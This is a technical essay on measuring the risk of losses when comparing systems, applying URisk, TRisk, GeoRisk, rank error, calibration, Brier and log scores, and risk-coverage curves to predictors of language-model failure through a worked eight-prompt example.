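They call a loss significant if TR is below −2. For model X on P3, TR is −1.93 at α = 0, −2.34 at α = 1 and −2.67 at α = 5. With the threshold of −2.36 for eight prompts, the loss is significant only at α = 5. Yet the loss is certainly real, because both success rates are based on thousands of answers. TR measures how unusual a loss is compared with the same system's other results, so it can be used to spot outliers. Finding out whether a particular loss is real requires running both systems on that prompt repeatedly, since a single sampled answer from the baseline might have been lucky.

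### The bias of a single baseline

URisk favours systems that succeed and fail on the same queries as the baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 1 on one query and 0 on another. A system with the same two scores has no losses, so its URisk is 0. A system with the scores reversed has the same average, but its mean gain and mean loss are both 0.5, so at α = 1 its URisk is −0.5. If the organisers had picked the second system's scores as the baseline, the first system's URisk would have been −0.5 and the second's 0.

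*Tackling Biased Baselines in the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (Dinçer, Ounis and Macdonald, 2014) reports this effect in the 2012 TREC runs. Measured against TREC's own baseline at α = 10, srchvrs12c09 came first of eight runs and uogTrA44xi came fourth. With another run, irra12c, as the baseline, the two swapped places. Both uogTrA44xi and irra12c used the Terrier search platform and closely related ranking methods.

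They tried each of the eight runs as the baseline and reported that the order changed significantly (Friedman test, p = 0.0003). That test detects consistent differences between groups, so it isn't obvious how it could show that an order is unstable. The rankings are better evidence. Most of the changes were among the four runs with the best averages, and a weaker run displaced one of them only once. The choice of baseline therefore affected how the good systems ranked against each other, but it hardly affected whether they ranked above the poor ones.

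A company replacing a system it already runs can reasonably set this objection aside. Its users are accustomed to the current system, and a replacement that fails on different queries will give some of them worse results than before. The company therefore wants the measure to favour a replacement that resembles the current system. Dinçer and colleagues accept a single baseline for such before-and-after comparisons, but they object to using one team's system as the reference for unrelated systems.

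For comparisons between unrelated systems, they suggest replacing the baseline's score on each query with the mean, median or maximum score of all the systems on that query. On the TREC runs, all three gave almost the same ranking as average quality did, at both α = 5 and α = 10. With the maximum, the rankings have to match, because no system can beat the best score on a query. Without gains, URisk is (1 + α) times the difference between the system's average and the baseline's, so sorting by it is the same as sorting by average quality.

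A mean baseline can measure risk separately from average quality. Suppose the baseline on each prompt is the mean of the current model, X and Y. At α = 5, X then has a URisk of −0.23 and Y has a URisk of 0.03, even though their averages are equal. Dinçer and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that an unbiased baseline can't separate the two. Their eight runs happened not to include a case like X and Y.

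In 2014, TREC supplied two baselines from different search systems, and groups could also provide their own (Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2015, *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview*). Using two baselines makes it easier to notice when a result depends on the choice of baseline, but someone still has to decide what to do when the two lead to different conclusions.

### ZRisk and GeoRisk

Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis (2016), in *Risk-sensitive evaluation and learning to rank using multiple baselines*, went on to replace the single baseline with an expected score for each system on each query. They derived the idea from the chi-squared statistic, which statisticians use to compare the counts in a table with what its row and column totals would lead them to expect. Let x be the score of one system on one query. In the standard chi-squared calculation, the expected score e is

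e = (system's total over all queries × query's total over all systems) / grand total

ZRisk divides each difference by √e and gives the negative differences extra weight:

ZRisk = Σ (x − e)/√e over queries where x > e, plus (1 + α) Σ (x − e)/√e over queries where x < e

Each system's expected scores add up to its actual total. Before the division by √e, its positive and negative differences therefore cancel out exactly, whether the system is good or bad. ZRisk depends mainly on how unevenly a system performs compared with the others, and a consistently poor system can do well on it. GeoRisk corrects for this by combining ZRisk with average quality:

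GeoRisk = √(E × Φ(ZRisk/c))

E is the system's mean score, and c is the number of queries. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps zero to 0.5. GeoRisk is named after the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A system needs both a good average and even performance to get a high GeoRisk.

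For the three models, the totals over the eight prompts are 4.8, 5.6 and 5.6, out of a grand total of 16. Model X is therefore expected to get 35% of the total on every prompt. On P3 the three scores add up to 1.85, so X's expected score is 0.6475. Its actual score is 0.20, and the difference divided by √0.6475 is −0.556. On P8 its expected score is 0.21 and its actual score is 0.35, which contributes +0.306. Doing the same for all the prompts gives these results:

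| | Current model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score E | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Sum of positive terms | 0.532 | 0.797 | 0.266 |
| Sum of negative terms, before weighting | −0.718 | −0.650 | −0.241 |
| ZRisk at α = 0 | −0.186 | 0.147 | 0.025 |
| GeoRisk at α = 0 | 0.543 | 0.596 | 0.592 |
| ZRisk at α = 1 | −0.904 | −0.503 | −0.216 |
| GeoRisk at α = 1 | 0.523 | 0.577 | 0.585 |
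| ZRisk at α = 5 | −3.774 | −3.103 | −1.180 |
| GeoRisk at α = 5 | 0.437 | 0.494 | 0.556 |

X is slightly ahead of Y at α = 0 because dividing by √e gives more weight to prompts on which all the models do badly, and X has the best score on P8. Y moves ahead at α = 1, and the gap widens as α increases.

Some of these "losses" would puzzle a user. Y raises the success rate on P8 from 0.05 to 0.20 but gets a small penalty because X did even better. All three models score 0.95 on P1, but X and Y get a penalty because their higher totals raise their expected score to 0.9975. If all three had scored a perfect 1 on P1, the expected score for X and Y would have been about 1.05, which no model could reach.

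GeoRisk reduces the influence of any one baseline, but its results depend on which systems are in the table. Adding a fourth model would change the expected scores of the other three and could change their order. That is acceptable for a competition with a fixed list of entrants, but less so for a company that only wants to know whether a new model will spoil answers its users rely on. URisk, computed against the current system, measures that more directly.

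### Choosing alpha

There is no agreed value of α, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Benham and colleagues looked at ten papers that used these measures. Four used 1, 5 and 10, two used only 5, two used only 2, one used 1, 5, 10 and 20, and one used 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The 1 in 1 + α also causes mistakes. A reader who sees α = 2 might reasonably think that losses count double, when they count triple. Benham and colleagues propose replacing 1 + α with a single weight. A high URisk is currently good, which is confusing given its name, so they also propose reversing the sign to make a high score mean high risk.

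Benham and colleagues base their default value on prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people make choices involving risk. Tversky and Kahneman found that people considered a bet fair only if they could win about twice as much money as they could lose, which would make α = 1 a natural reference point. Benham and colleagues acknowledge that money is very different from search results and that only user studies could establish the right value. Another problem with the analogy is that people feel a loss relative to what they had or expected, and a user who never saw the baseline's answer has nothing to compare with. The factor of two is more plausible when a company replaces a system that people already use than when researchers compare new systems with a standard baseline.

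In their work on TRisk, Dinçer and colleagues used URisk to train a ranking model on 9,685 web queries, with a simple keyword ranking as the baseline. Without the extra weight, the trained model did worse than the baseline on 2,080 queries, and on 1,180 of them it lost more than 20% of the baseline's score. At α = 5 these counts fell to 1,992 and 1,036, while average quality (NDCG@10) fell from 0.480 to 0.470. At α = 20 average quality fell further, to 0.448, but the counts rose to 2,040 and 1,042, and the ratio of total losses to total gains was worse than with no extra weight. The best value will differ elsewhere, but these results are a good reason not to assume that a higher α is safer.

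The problem is easier to avoid in evaluation because URisk depends on only two facts about a system, its mean gain and its mean loss. If a researcher reports both, readers can apply any α or work out the value at which the system stops being better than the baseline. Two systems' URisk lines cross at most once, so comparing them requires only the α at which the preference changes. For X and Y, that α is 0, since they tie there and Y wins at every higher value.

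### Large losses and small ones

However the evaluator sets α, URisk treats a loss of 0.60 on one prompt as equal to losses of 0.10 on six. Benham and colleagues doubt that users would agree, because earlier studies of search found that people often can't notice small differences in quality. They tried a curve that gives small changes very little weight:

s(x) = 1.38426x³ − 0.51659x² + 0.11578x

Here x is the difference from the baseline on one query. The curve gives a loss of 1 about twice the weight of a gain of 1, as URisk does at α = 1. But the curve counts one loss of 0.60 as 0.55 and six losses of 0.10 as 0.11 in total, while URisk would count either case as 1.2.

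Benham and colleagues take the double weight on losses from prospect theory and the curve's flat middle from the search studies. In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's curve is instead steepest near zero and flattens out for large gains and losses, so it would make six small losses worse than one large one. Nobody has yet tested which shape better fits users' reactions to bad answers.

They then compared the curve with the usual straight lines on the 48 runs from TREC 2012. They measured the agreement between rankings with a score that gives more weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The score was 0.90 for URisk and 0.94 for GeoRisk, but only 0.32 for ZRisk. They concluded that the curve made little practical difference, but noted that they had tried only one collection and one quality measure.

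Their results for individual runs are less reassuring. With losses counted double, two of the eight leading runs scored better than the baseline on URisk but worse than it on the curve, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The same happens with model X, whose score at α = 1 changes from 0.025 to −0.055. A ranking of many systems can stay nearly the same while the decision whether to replace the baseline changes for some of them.

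Other measures avoid both α and a fitted curve. *IF-GEO* (2026), which is about rewriting web pages so that AI search engines show them more prominently, uses three: the largest drop on any single query, the mean squared loss, and the share of queries that are no worse than before. Model X has the same mean loss, 0.075, as a model that loses 0.10 on six of the eight prompts. X is worse on the first two measures, with a largest drop of 0.60 instead of 0.10 and a mean squared loss of 0.045 instead of 0.0075. It is better on the third, because seven of its eight prompts are no worse than before, compared with two for the other model.

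## Applying risk-sensitive measures to failure predictors

URisk compares two systems query by query, so both need a score on every query. Failure predictors don't come with a score for their accuracy on each prompt, and Kendall's tau doesn't provide one because it measures how well a predictor orders a whole set of prompts. To use URisk on predictors, an evaluator first has to measure how wrong each predictor was about each prompt.

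### Rank error

Search researchers proposed a way to do this in 2021. Their scaled absolute rank error (sARE) is the distance between a query's predicted rank and its true rank, divided by the number of queries n:

sARE = |predicted rank − true rank| / n

The mean over all n queries is called sMARE. In the running example, the ranks order the prompts from most to least likely to succeed.

| Prompt | True place | A's place | sARE of A | B's place | sARE of B |
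|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.125 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| P4 | 4 | 5 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.125 |
| P5 | 5 | 6 | 0.125 | 6 | 0.125 |
| P6 | 6 | 7 | 0.125 | 5 | 0.125 |
| P7 | 7 | 8 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.125 |
| P8 | 8 | 4 | 0.500 | 7 | 0.125 |
| Mean (sMARE) | | | 0.125 | | 0.125 |

A perfect order has an sMARE of 0 and a complete reversal has 0.5. A random order of eight prompts averages 0.33. Both predictors score well below 0.33, but sMARE doesn't separate them any more than Kendall's tau did.

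Tau and sMARE are closely related. In any ranking without ties, the total distance in places is at least the number of reversed pairs and at most twice that number. A and B each reverse four pairs, and each has a total distance of eight places. In the study that introduced sARE, which compared sixteen search predictors on 249 queries, the correlation between sMARE and tau was −0.99 or stronger in all fifteen search configurations (it is negative because a low sMARE is good). The average therefore adds very little to tau, and the separate sARE values are more useful.

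Even those values depend on the other prompts. A's only mistake is putting P8 in fourth place, which pushes P4, P5, P6 and P7 down by one place each. Half of A's total error therefore comes from prompts that it ordered correctly relative to one another. Without P8, A would have no errors. *Breaking Flat* (2026) raises a similar objection, that sMARE still requires several queries, and offers a per-query measure that works with only one.

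The pointwise method of Datta and colleagues avoids the problem by comparing values instead of ranks. Once the predictor's scale is fixed, the error on one query doesn't depend on the other queries. In their experiments, this method and sARE ranked seven search predictors in much the same order, with a Kendall's tau between 0.85 and 0.89 depending on the retrieval method.

On the eight prompts, measuring error in values leads to a different conclusion from measuring it in ranks. If each predictor again assigns the eight true success rates to the prompts in its own order, A gives P8 a 70% chance of success when the true rate is 5%. A's mean error is 0.163, compared with 0.125 for B. A shift of four places changes the success rate more at the bottom of this list (from 0.70 to 0.05) than at the top (from 0.95 to 0.60). Rank error ignores that difference, but it works with predictors whose scores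 have no natural scale, which is probably why search researchers preferred it.

### Analysis of variance

With an error for every prompt and predictor, an evaluator can ask where the errors come from. Analysis of variance splits the variation in a table of numbers among the factors that produced it. The simplest model for this purpose is

error = overall mean + effect of the prompt + effect of the predictor + remainder

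In the table above, the choice of predictor has no effect on average, because both columns have the same mean. Half of the variation comes from the prompts, since the average error is 0.31 on P8 and only 0.06 on P1, P2 and P3. The other half comes from an interaction between predictor and prompt: A does better on the first three prompts and B does better on P8. With only one error per prompt and predictor, the interaction can't be separated from noise, so a real study needs repeated measurements, such as several phrasings of each prompt.

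The paper that introduced sARE used this approach to look for differences between predictors that correlation could not detect. It compared sixteen predictors, which make 120 pairs. Resampling the queries and comparing the predictors' taus showed significant differences in 57 pairs. Resampling with sARE raised the count to 74, and an analysis of variance over all fifteen search configurations raised it to 96.

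The last increase is weaker evidence than it appears. All fifteen configurations used the same retrieval model and queries, and differed only in how they handled common words and word endings. A predictor that misjudges a query in one configuration will probably misjudge it in the other fourteen. The analysis treated these results as separate observations, so its margin of error is too small for conclusions about new queries. The increase from 57 to 74 is better evidence because both counts came from resampling queries.

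The analysis also found that the query affected the prediction error much more than the predictor did. It identified two queries with unusually large errors, which a correlation coefficient would not have revealed. For "postmenopausal estrogen Britain", the average error was 0.83, so most predictors placed it near the wrong end of the list. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five phrasings of each query, it was still the worst, at 0.65. The other query, "opening adoption records", was no longer an outlier, which suggests that its wording had been the problem.

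But some prompts have large errors because of their position in the list. A prompt at either end can be misplaced by nearly the list's full length, while one in the middle can be misplaced by only about half of it. If the eight prompts are ordered at random, the expected error is 0.44 for P1 and P8 and 0.25 for P4 and P5. Anyone using sARE to find prompts that are hard to predict should compare each prompt's error with the expected error for a random order at the same position.

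### When outcomes are only right or wrong

Ties are a more serious problem with language models. Researchers often sample one answer per prompt and mark it correct or incorrect, which leaves only two outcomes. The usual rule, which the paper that introduced sARE also recommends, gives tied items the average of the ranks they occupy.

If a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly, the 80 successes share a true rank of 40.5 and the 20 failures share a true rank of 90.5. A predictor that ranks every success ahead of every failure has an AUROC of 1. But it must also rank the successes in some order, and each one's distance from 40.5 adds to the error. Its sMARE is 0.17. A predictor that gives all 100 prompts the same score, and so a predicted rank of 50.5, has a better sMARE of 0.16, although its scores carry no information.

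In general, let p be the share of prompts that the model answers correctly. For a large set, the two scores are

perfect order without ties: (1 − 2p(1 − p)) / 4

same score for every prompt: p(1 − p)

A constant score gets a lower (better) sMARE than a perfect ordering whenever p, the share of prompts the model answers correctly, is above 79% or below 21%. GPT-OSS-20B answered 86.6% of its mathematics problems correctly at low effort. At that share, a perfect ordering would have an sMARE of 0.19, and a constant score would have 0.12.

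Any risk-sensitive measure built on sARE has the same fault. The fault doesn't affect the eight prompts because their success rates are all different and come from thousands of answers. With only one answer per prompt, AUROC is much safer, since it is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 when every prompt gets the same score.

### Robustness in search predictors

Nascimento, de Sousa, Alvarenga, Gonçalves, Faggioli and Ferro (2025) combined the two lines of research in *A Robustness Assessment of Query Performance Prediction (QPP) Methods*. They applied URisk, TRisk and GeoRisk to predictors of search quality on three TREC test collections: Deep Learning 2019, Deep Learning 2020 and Robust04, whose 249 queries are used in much of the work on correlation. They concluded that a predictor with a high correlation is not necessarily robust, and that the risk-sensitive measures revealed important variations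 in predictors' performance. In their view, relying on correlation and sMARE alone could be misleading.

Part of this conclusion follows from the definitions. A correlation coefficient uses only one predictor and the outcomes, so it can't depend on how that predictor's errors compare with a baseline's. Experiments are needed to show that real predictors differ in this way, and Faggioli and Ferro report that they do on all three collections. They tested predictors of how well a search engine had served a query and did not study language models.

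The calculation below applies these measures to A and B to see whether the measures favour the predictors a user would want. It is an illustration and does not reproduce the procedure of the 2025 study.

### A and B as each other's baseline

URisk requires scores where higher is better, so each predictor's score on a prompt is 1 − sARE. B scores 0.875 on every prompt. A scores 1 on P1 to P3, 0.875 on P4 to P7 and 0.5 on P8.

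Suppose B is the baseline. A gains 0.125 on each of the first three prompts, ties on the next four and loses 0.375 on P8. The mean gain and the mean loss are both 0.375/8, or 0.047, so

URisk = 0.047 − (1 + α) × 0.047 = −0.047α

If A is the baseline instead, B loses 0.125 on each of the first three prompts and gains 0.375 on P8. The mean gain and mean loss are again both 0.047, so URisk is again −0.047α. The two predictors tie at α = 0, but at any higher value, whichever one is the baseline looks better than its replacement.

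Raising α can't break the tie between one loss of 0.375 and three losses of 0.125, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. Benham and colleagues noted that URisk, TRisk, ZRisk and GeoRisk all penalise losses by a linear factor.

TRisk does separate the two predictors, but in an odd direction. At α = 1, the doubled losses produce these contributions:

| | P1 to P3, each | P4 to P7, each | P8 | Mean (URisk) | Standard error | TRisk |
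|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.125 | 0 | −0.750 | −0.047 | 0.103 | −0.46 |
| B against A | −0.250 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.047 | 0.074 | −0.63 |

B has the lower TRisk, so its three small losses look worse than A's one large loss. The large loss raises A's standard error, which brings A's TRisk closer to zero. B also has the higher Spearman and Pearson correlations, so someone could cite this example as a case of high correlation without robustness, even though B is the predictor that recognises P8 as a probable failure.

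Neither TRisk value is close to significant, since the threshold for eight prompts is 2.36. No choice of α would make either value significant, because as α grows, TRisk approaches −1 for A and −2.05 for B without going beyond those limits.

The statistic TR, which Dinçer and colleagues use to look for significant losses on individual queries, gives a more useful result. At α = 1, A's loss on P8 has a TR of −2.58 and passes the threshold, while each of B's losses has a TR of −1.19. At α = 0, A's loss has a TR of −2.29 and narrowly misses the threshold. An evaluator who looked at these values as well as the average would at least notice P8.

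GeoRisk needs no single baseline, so A and B can be entered together.

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRisk of A | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.622 |
| GeoRisk of B | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.630 |

B is slightly ahead throughout. GeoRisk weights shortfalls more heavily where the expected score is low. The expected score is 0.69 on P8 and 0.94 on P1 to P3, so A's shortfall on P8 counts slightly more than B's three shortfalls combined.

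On the same sixteen rank errors, the predictors tie under URisk, A does better under TRisk, and B does better under GeoRisk. The margins are small, and a larger set of prompts might produce a clearer result, but it would not necessarily remove the disagreement, which comes from the formulas.

### A large error can be a small loss

The baseline can hide an error completely. If the baseline is a third predictor that also puts P8 in fourth place, A has no loss on P8. URisk measures how far a predictor falls below the baseline, but the severity of a mistake depends on how wrong the prediction was and what happened as a result, regardless of the baseline.

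The effect also appears with the simplest baseline, a predictor that gives all eight prompts the same score. Each prompt then has a predicted rank of 4.5, and the baseline's errors range from 0.0625 in the middle of the list to 0.4375 at either end. A's error on P8 is 0.5 and the baseline's is 0.4375, so A's loss is only 0.0625. A has the same loss on P4, which it misplaced by just one position.

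| | URisk, α = 0 | URisk, α = 1 | URisk, α = 5 | TRisk, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | −0.047 | −0.234 | −0.46 |
| B against A | 0 | −0.047 | −0.234 | −0.63 |
| A against a constant score | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.008 | 1.33 |
| B against a constant score | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.047 | 1.79 |

B now has the higher TRisk, reversing the earlier result. It also has the higher URisk at every α above zero, because its losses to the constant score total 0.125 and A's total 0.1875. This conclusion seems right, but A's extra loss on P8 is no larger than its loss on any other prompt. B's advantage would be the same if A's third loss had been on a prompt in the middle of the list.

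Combining several baselines, as Dinçer and colleagues did with GeoRisk, makes the result depend less on any one predictor, but it still doesn't measure severity. If every predictor in the comparison misjudges P8 equally badly, P8 will barely affect their ranking.

Rank error also doesn't depend on the kind of prompt that is misranked. The earlier predictor with the order P2 P3 P4 P5 P1 P6 P7 P8 makes A's mistake at the other end of the list and has an sMARE of 0.125. Against B, its URisk is −0.047α and its TRisk at α = 1 is −0.46, the same as for A, but its mistake would lead only to an unnecessary check.

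In most uses, overrating a prompt is more dangerous than underrating it, because the answer to an overrated prompt may reach the user unchecked. But averaging only the overrating errors can't separate two predictors that sMARE couldn't. In any ranking, every place that one prompt moves up is a place that another moves down, so total overrating is always half of the total rank error. For example, A overrates P8 by 0.5, while B overrates P2, P4, P6 and P8 by 0.125 each, so both totals are 0.5. URisk on these one-sided errors is still −0.047α in both directions.

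Other adjustments do separate them, such as squaring the rank errors, as Spearman's coefficient does. If the score is 1 minus the squared sARE and A is the baseline, B's URisk is 0.023 at α = 0 and 0.018 at α = 1, and it stays positive until α reaches 4. With B as the baseline, A's URisk is already negative at α = 0. The inventors of sARE considered squared errors but found that they detected significant differences in 68 pairs of predictors, compared with 74 for absolute errors. That is a good reason to prefer absolute errors for finding differences between predictors, but it doesn't show how much harm an error does.

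Squaring still penalizes equal rank errors on P1 and P8 equally. An evaluator can instead weight each rank error by the model's chance of failing the prompt, which is 0.05 for P1 and 0.95 for P8. The weighted mean error is 0.223 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.047 for the predictor that underrates P1. Other weights are possible. A hospital might weight prompts by the harm a wrong answer could do, since the prompts a model fails most often aren't always the ones where failure matters most.

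Dinçer and colleagues saw a similar weakness in URisk when they used it to train ranking models: it applies the same α to every query, however risky. They proposed distributing the extra weight in proportion to each query's TR. With B as the baseline, this would put more weight on A's loss on P8. But TR is still calculated from losses against a baseline, so it can't reveal a mistake that the baseline shares. An evaluator can measure severity directly with the largest error or with conditional value at risk, which is the average of the largest errors, up to a given fraction of all cases.

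### What the comparison adds to correlation

Despite these limits, comparing predictors prompt by prompt can reveal differences that correlation can't. Suppose a team uses B to decide which answers a person should check, and is considering replacing it with A. Because A and B have equal taus, the change might seem to make no difference. The comparison behind URisk shows that A would improve the ranking of three prompts the model usually gets right but misplace P8. Most teams would reject A once they saw these changes, without calculating URisk or choosing an α.

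The mean gain and mean loss are also more informative separately than combined. If two predictors with the same sMARE make almost identical errors, both the gain and the loss are close to zero. If they err on entirely different prompts, both are large, and it may be worth combining the predictors. On the eight prompts, averaging A's and B's rankings puts P8 fifth, ahead of P5, P6 and P7. That is a better place for P8 than A gives it but a worse one than B does, so combining the predictors wouldn't help much here.

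The baseline should depend on the decision the comparison will inform. A team replacing a predictor should compare the new one with the one it already uses. Researchers proposing a new method could use a simple baseline, such as question length or a linear model on word counts. If the new method does worse than the word-count model on a recognisable group of prompts, that group is worth examining even when the new method has the higher average score.

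Nobody seems to have published URisk, TRisk or GeoRisk scores for predictors of language model failure, so it is unclear whether predictors with high correlations there have losses like those reported for search. Comparing the linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B with the word-count model would be a good first test. The probe had the higher AUROC, but AUROC doesn't show which problems it ranked worse than the word-count model did. Identifying them would require sampling many answers to each problem, because with only five, many success rates would be tied and many apparent losses would be noise.

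## Probabilities of failure and the choice to abstain

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer only prompts that it has at least a 90% chance of getting right. The hospital needs a probability of success for each prompt, because neither a ranking of prompts nor a list of losses against a baseline predictor shows where the 90% cutoff falls. These probabilities must also be calibrated, so that the model succeeds on about 90% of the prompts with a predicted 90% chance of success.

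### Calibration

This property is calibration. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, call a predictor calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a value r, a share r turn out positive. To measure how far a predictor is from this, they sort the cases into ten equally wide bins by predicted probability and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

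ECE = (1/n) Σ over bins |successes in the bin − sum of the predicted probabilities in the bin|

For comparison, a third predictor, C, gives each prompt a success probability of 0.90 plus a tenth of its true success rate. C gives P1 a 99.5% chance of success and P8 a 90.5% chance. C ranks the prompts perfectly, and its Kendall, Spearman and Pearson coefficients are all 1. But its average forecast is 96%, while the model succeeds 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.36. If A and B again assign the eight true success rates in their own orders, A's ECE is 0.16 and B's is 0.11.

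The result depends on how the predictions are binned. With two bins split at 50%, B's ECE falls to zero because its errors cancel within each bin. A predictor that gives every prompt a 60% chance has an ECE of zero with any number of bins, although it doesn't distinguish P1 from P8. Cruz and colleagues make the same point about constant forecasts. A low calibration error is therefore no evidence that a predictor is useful.

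Forecasts with the wrong levels are easier to correct than forecasts in the wrong order. Subtracting 0.90 from each of C's forecasts and multiplying the result by ten would make them perfect. In practice, a developer doesn't know the formula and has to fit a curve to prompts with known outcomes. A rising curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't move P8 below P4 in A's ranking. The fitted curve may also stop working when the prompts change.

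Language models often rank outcomes roughly correctly by likelihood but assign them probabilities that are too high or too low. Cruz and colleagues had 17 models predict facts about respondents to a US census survey, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. The models' answer probabilities ranked respondents well but were widely miscalibrated. Models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident, and untuned base models were underconfident. When the tuned models had to state a probability as a number, they were much better calibrated but ranked respondents slightly less well.

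*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on 31 datasets from fields such as finance and medicine. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24, while Llama-3.1-8B had 0.71 and 0.17. On many datasets, a model's forecasts were consistently too high or consistently too low.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether these forecasts about people could reveal the model's own mistakes. They treated forecasts near 0 or 1 as confident and forecasts near 0.5 as doubtful. This measure separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC between about 0.4 and nearly 0.9, depending on the task, and it worked best on tasks where the model was already good. A system that abstains on doubtful cases would therefore benefit least on tasks where the model predicts poorly.

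### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Two common scores are sensitive to both order and levels. If f is the predicted chance of success and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f − y)²

log score = −(1/n) Σ [y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

Lower is better for both. The log score is the quantity that VAP3 minimises in training.

Both scores reward a predictor for reporting what it has reason to expect. If the true chance of success on a prompt is s, the expected Brier score is

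s(1 − f)² + (1 − s)f² = (f − s)² + s(1 − s)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when f = s. The derivative of the expected log score with respect to f is (f − s)/(f(1 − f)), which is negative when f < s and positive when f > s, so the expected log score is also smallest at f = s. Statisticians call scores with this property proper.

The absolute error |f − y| is not a proper score. If a prompt has a 70% chance of success, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30. Pointwise evaluation of search predictors also uses absolute distances, which is harmless if the outcome is a graded quality or a well-measured success rate. With one right-or-wrong answer per prompt, absolute distances would reward exaggerated forecasts.

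Here are the expected scores on the eight prompts, with one fresh answer to each and natural logarithms:

| Predictor | ECE, ten bins | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 0 | 0.157 | 0.476 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.178 | 0.558 |
| A | 0.16 | 0.225 | 0.653 |
| 60% for every prompt | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.354 | 1.196 |

C does worst on both scores, below a forecast that ignores the prompt. B does better than A on both, mostly because A gives P8 a 70% chance of success. Even a forecast that matched the true success rates would not score zero, since nobody can know in advance how a particular sampled answer will turn out.

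The Brier score and the log score differ mainly in how heavily they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If a predictor gives a prompt a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, the Brier score for that prompt is 0.998, barely more than the 0.980 for a forecast of 99%. The log score is 6.9, compared with 4.6 for a forecast of 99%. A single wrong forecast of 100% makes the average log score infinite. The log score's heavier penalty is useful if people will act on the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but it also means that one wrongly marked answer can determine which predictor scores better.

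Neither score means much without the model's overall success rate. On GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics problems at low effort, a constant forecast of the model's 86.6% success rate would have a Brier score of 0.116. That is better than any score in the table, and the forecast contains no information about individual problems. One remedy is to compare a predictor with the constant forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (p(1 − p))

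where p is the share of prompts the model gets right. A constant forecast of p has a skill of 0. On the eight prompts, A has 0.06, B has 0.26 and C has −0.47.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two measures describe the performance of a system that abstains: coverage, the share of prompts it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk more generally as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by the coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the system goes from answering only the prompt with the highest confidence to answering the whole set.

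| Prompts answered | Coverage | Error rate with A | Error rate with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| 6 | 75% | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 100% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

A is the better predictor if the system answers one or three prompts, and B is better if it answers four, five or six. With A, the error rate nearly triples when the system answers a fourth prompt, P8. Refusing more prompts usually lowers the error rate, but with A, answering four prompts instead of five raises it slightly, because the system refuses P4 but still answers P8.

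The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the table by averaging the error rates over all levels of coverage. It is 0.247 for A and 0.217 for B. A perfect ordering would score 0.199, and a random one would average 0.40.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this average puts too much weight on errors near the top of the ranking. A failure ranked first raises the selective risk however many prompts are answered, and raises it most when few are. In a set of 1,000 prompts, a failure ranked first adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one ranked 500th.

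B's mistakes are a small example of the effect. B swaps P1 and P2, whose success rates differ by 0.05, and P7 and P8, whose rates differ by 0.25. The first swap adds 0.006 to AURC and the second adds 0.004, although the difference in success rates is five times as large in the second.

The weighting can reverse a comparison between two models and their predictors. Suppose each predictor ranks ten prompts from least to most likely to fail. The first model fails on two prompts, which are ranked first and last. The second model fails on three, which are ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. The first pair has higher accuracy (80% against 70%) and higher AUROC (0.50 against 0.43), but worse AURC (0.303 against 0.259).

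Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of prompts instead of the number answered. The area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC) is the average rate of wrong answers that reach the user. A failure ranked first now counts only twice as much as one ranked halfway down. In the ten-prompt example, AUGRC is 0.11 for the first pair and 0.18 for the second, so the first pair scores better. On the original eight prompts, AUGRC is 0.174 for A and 0.152 for B.

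On six image datasets, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring a classifier's confidence by each measure, and the top three differed between the measures on five of the datasets. In one comparison, AURC gave the better score to the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its answers by confidence. The other method had 446 failures, but the few with the highest confidence accounted for much of its worse score. The images in those few failures were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Language model benchmarks also have wrong answer keys, so AURC could penalize a predictor for being confident about a correct answer.

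AURC does have some merit in the ten-prompt example, though. A company that plans to answer only the three prompts it trusts most should choose the second pair, which would make no errors on them, while the first would get one of the three wrong. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the curve when some levels of coverage are irrelevant.

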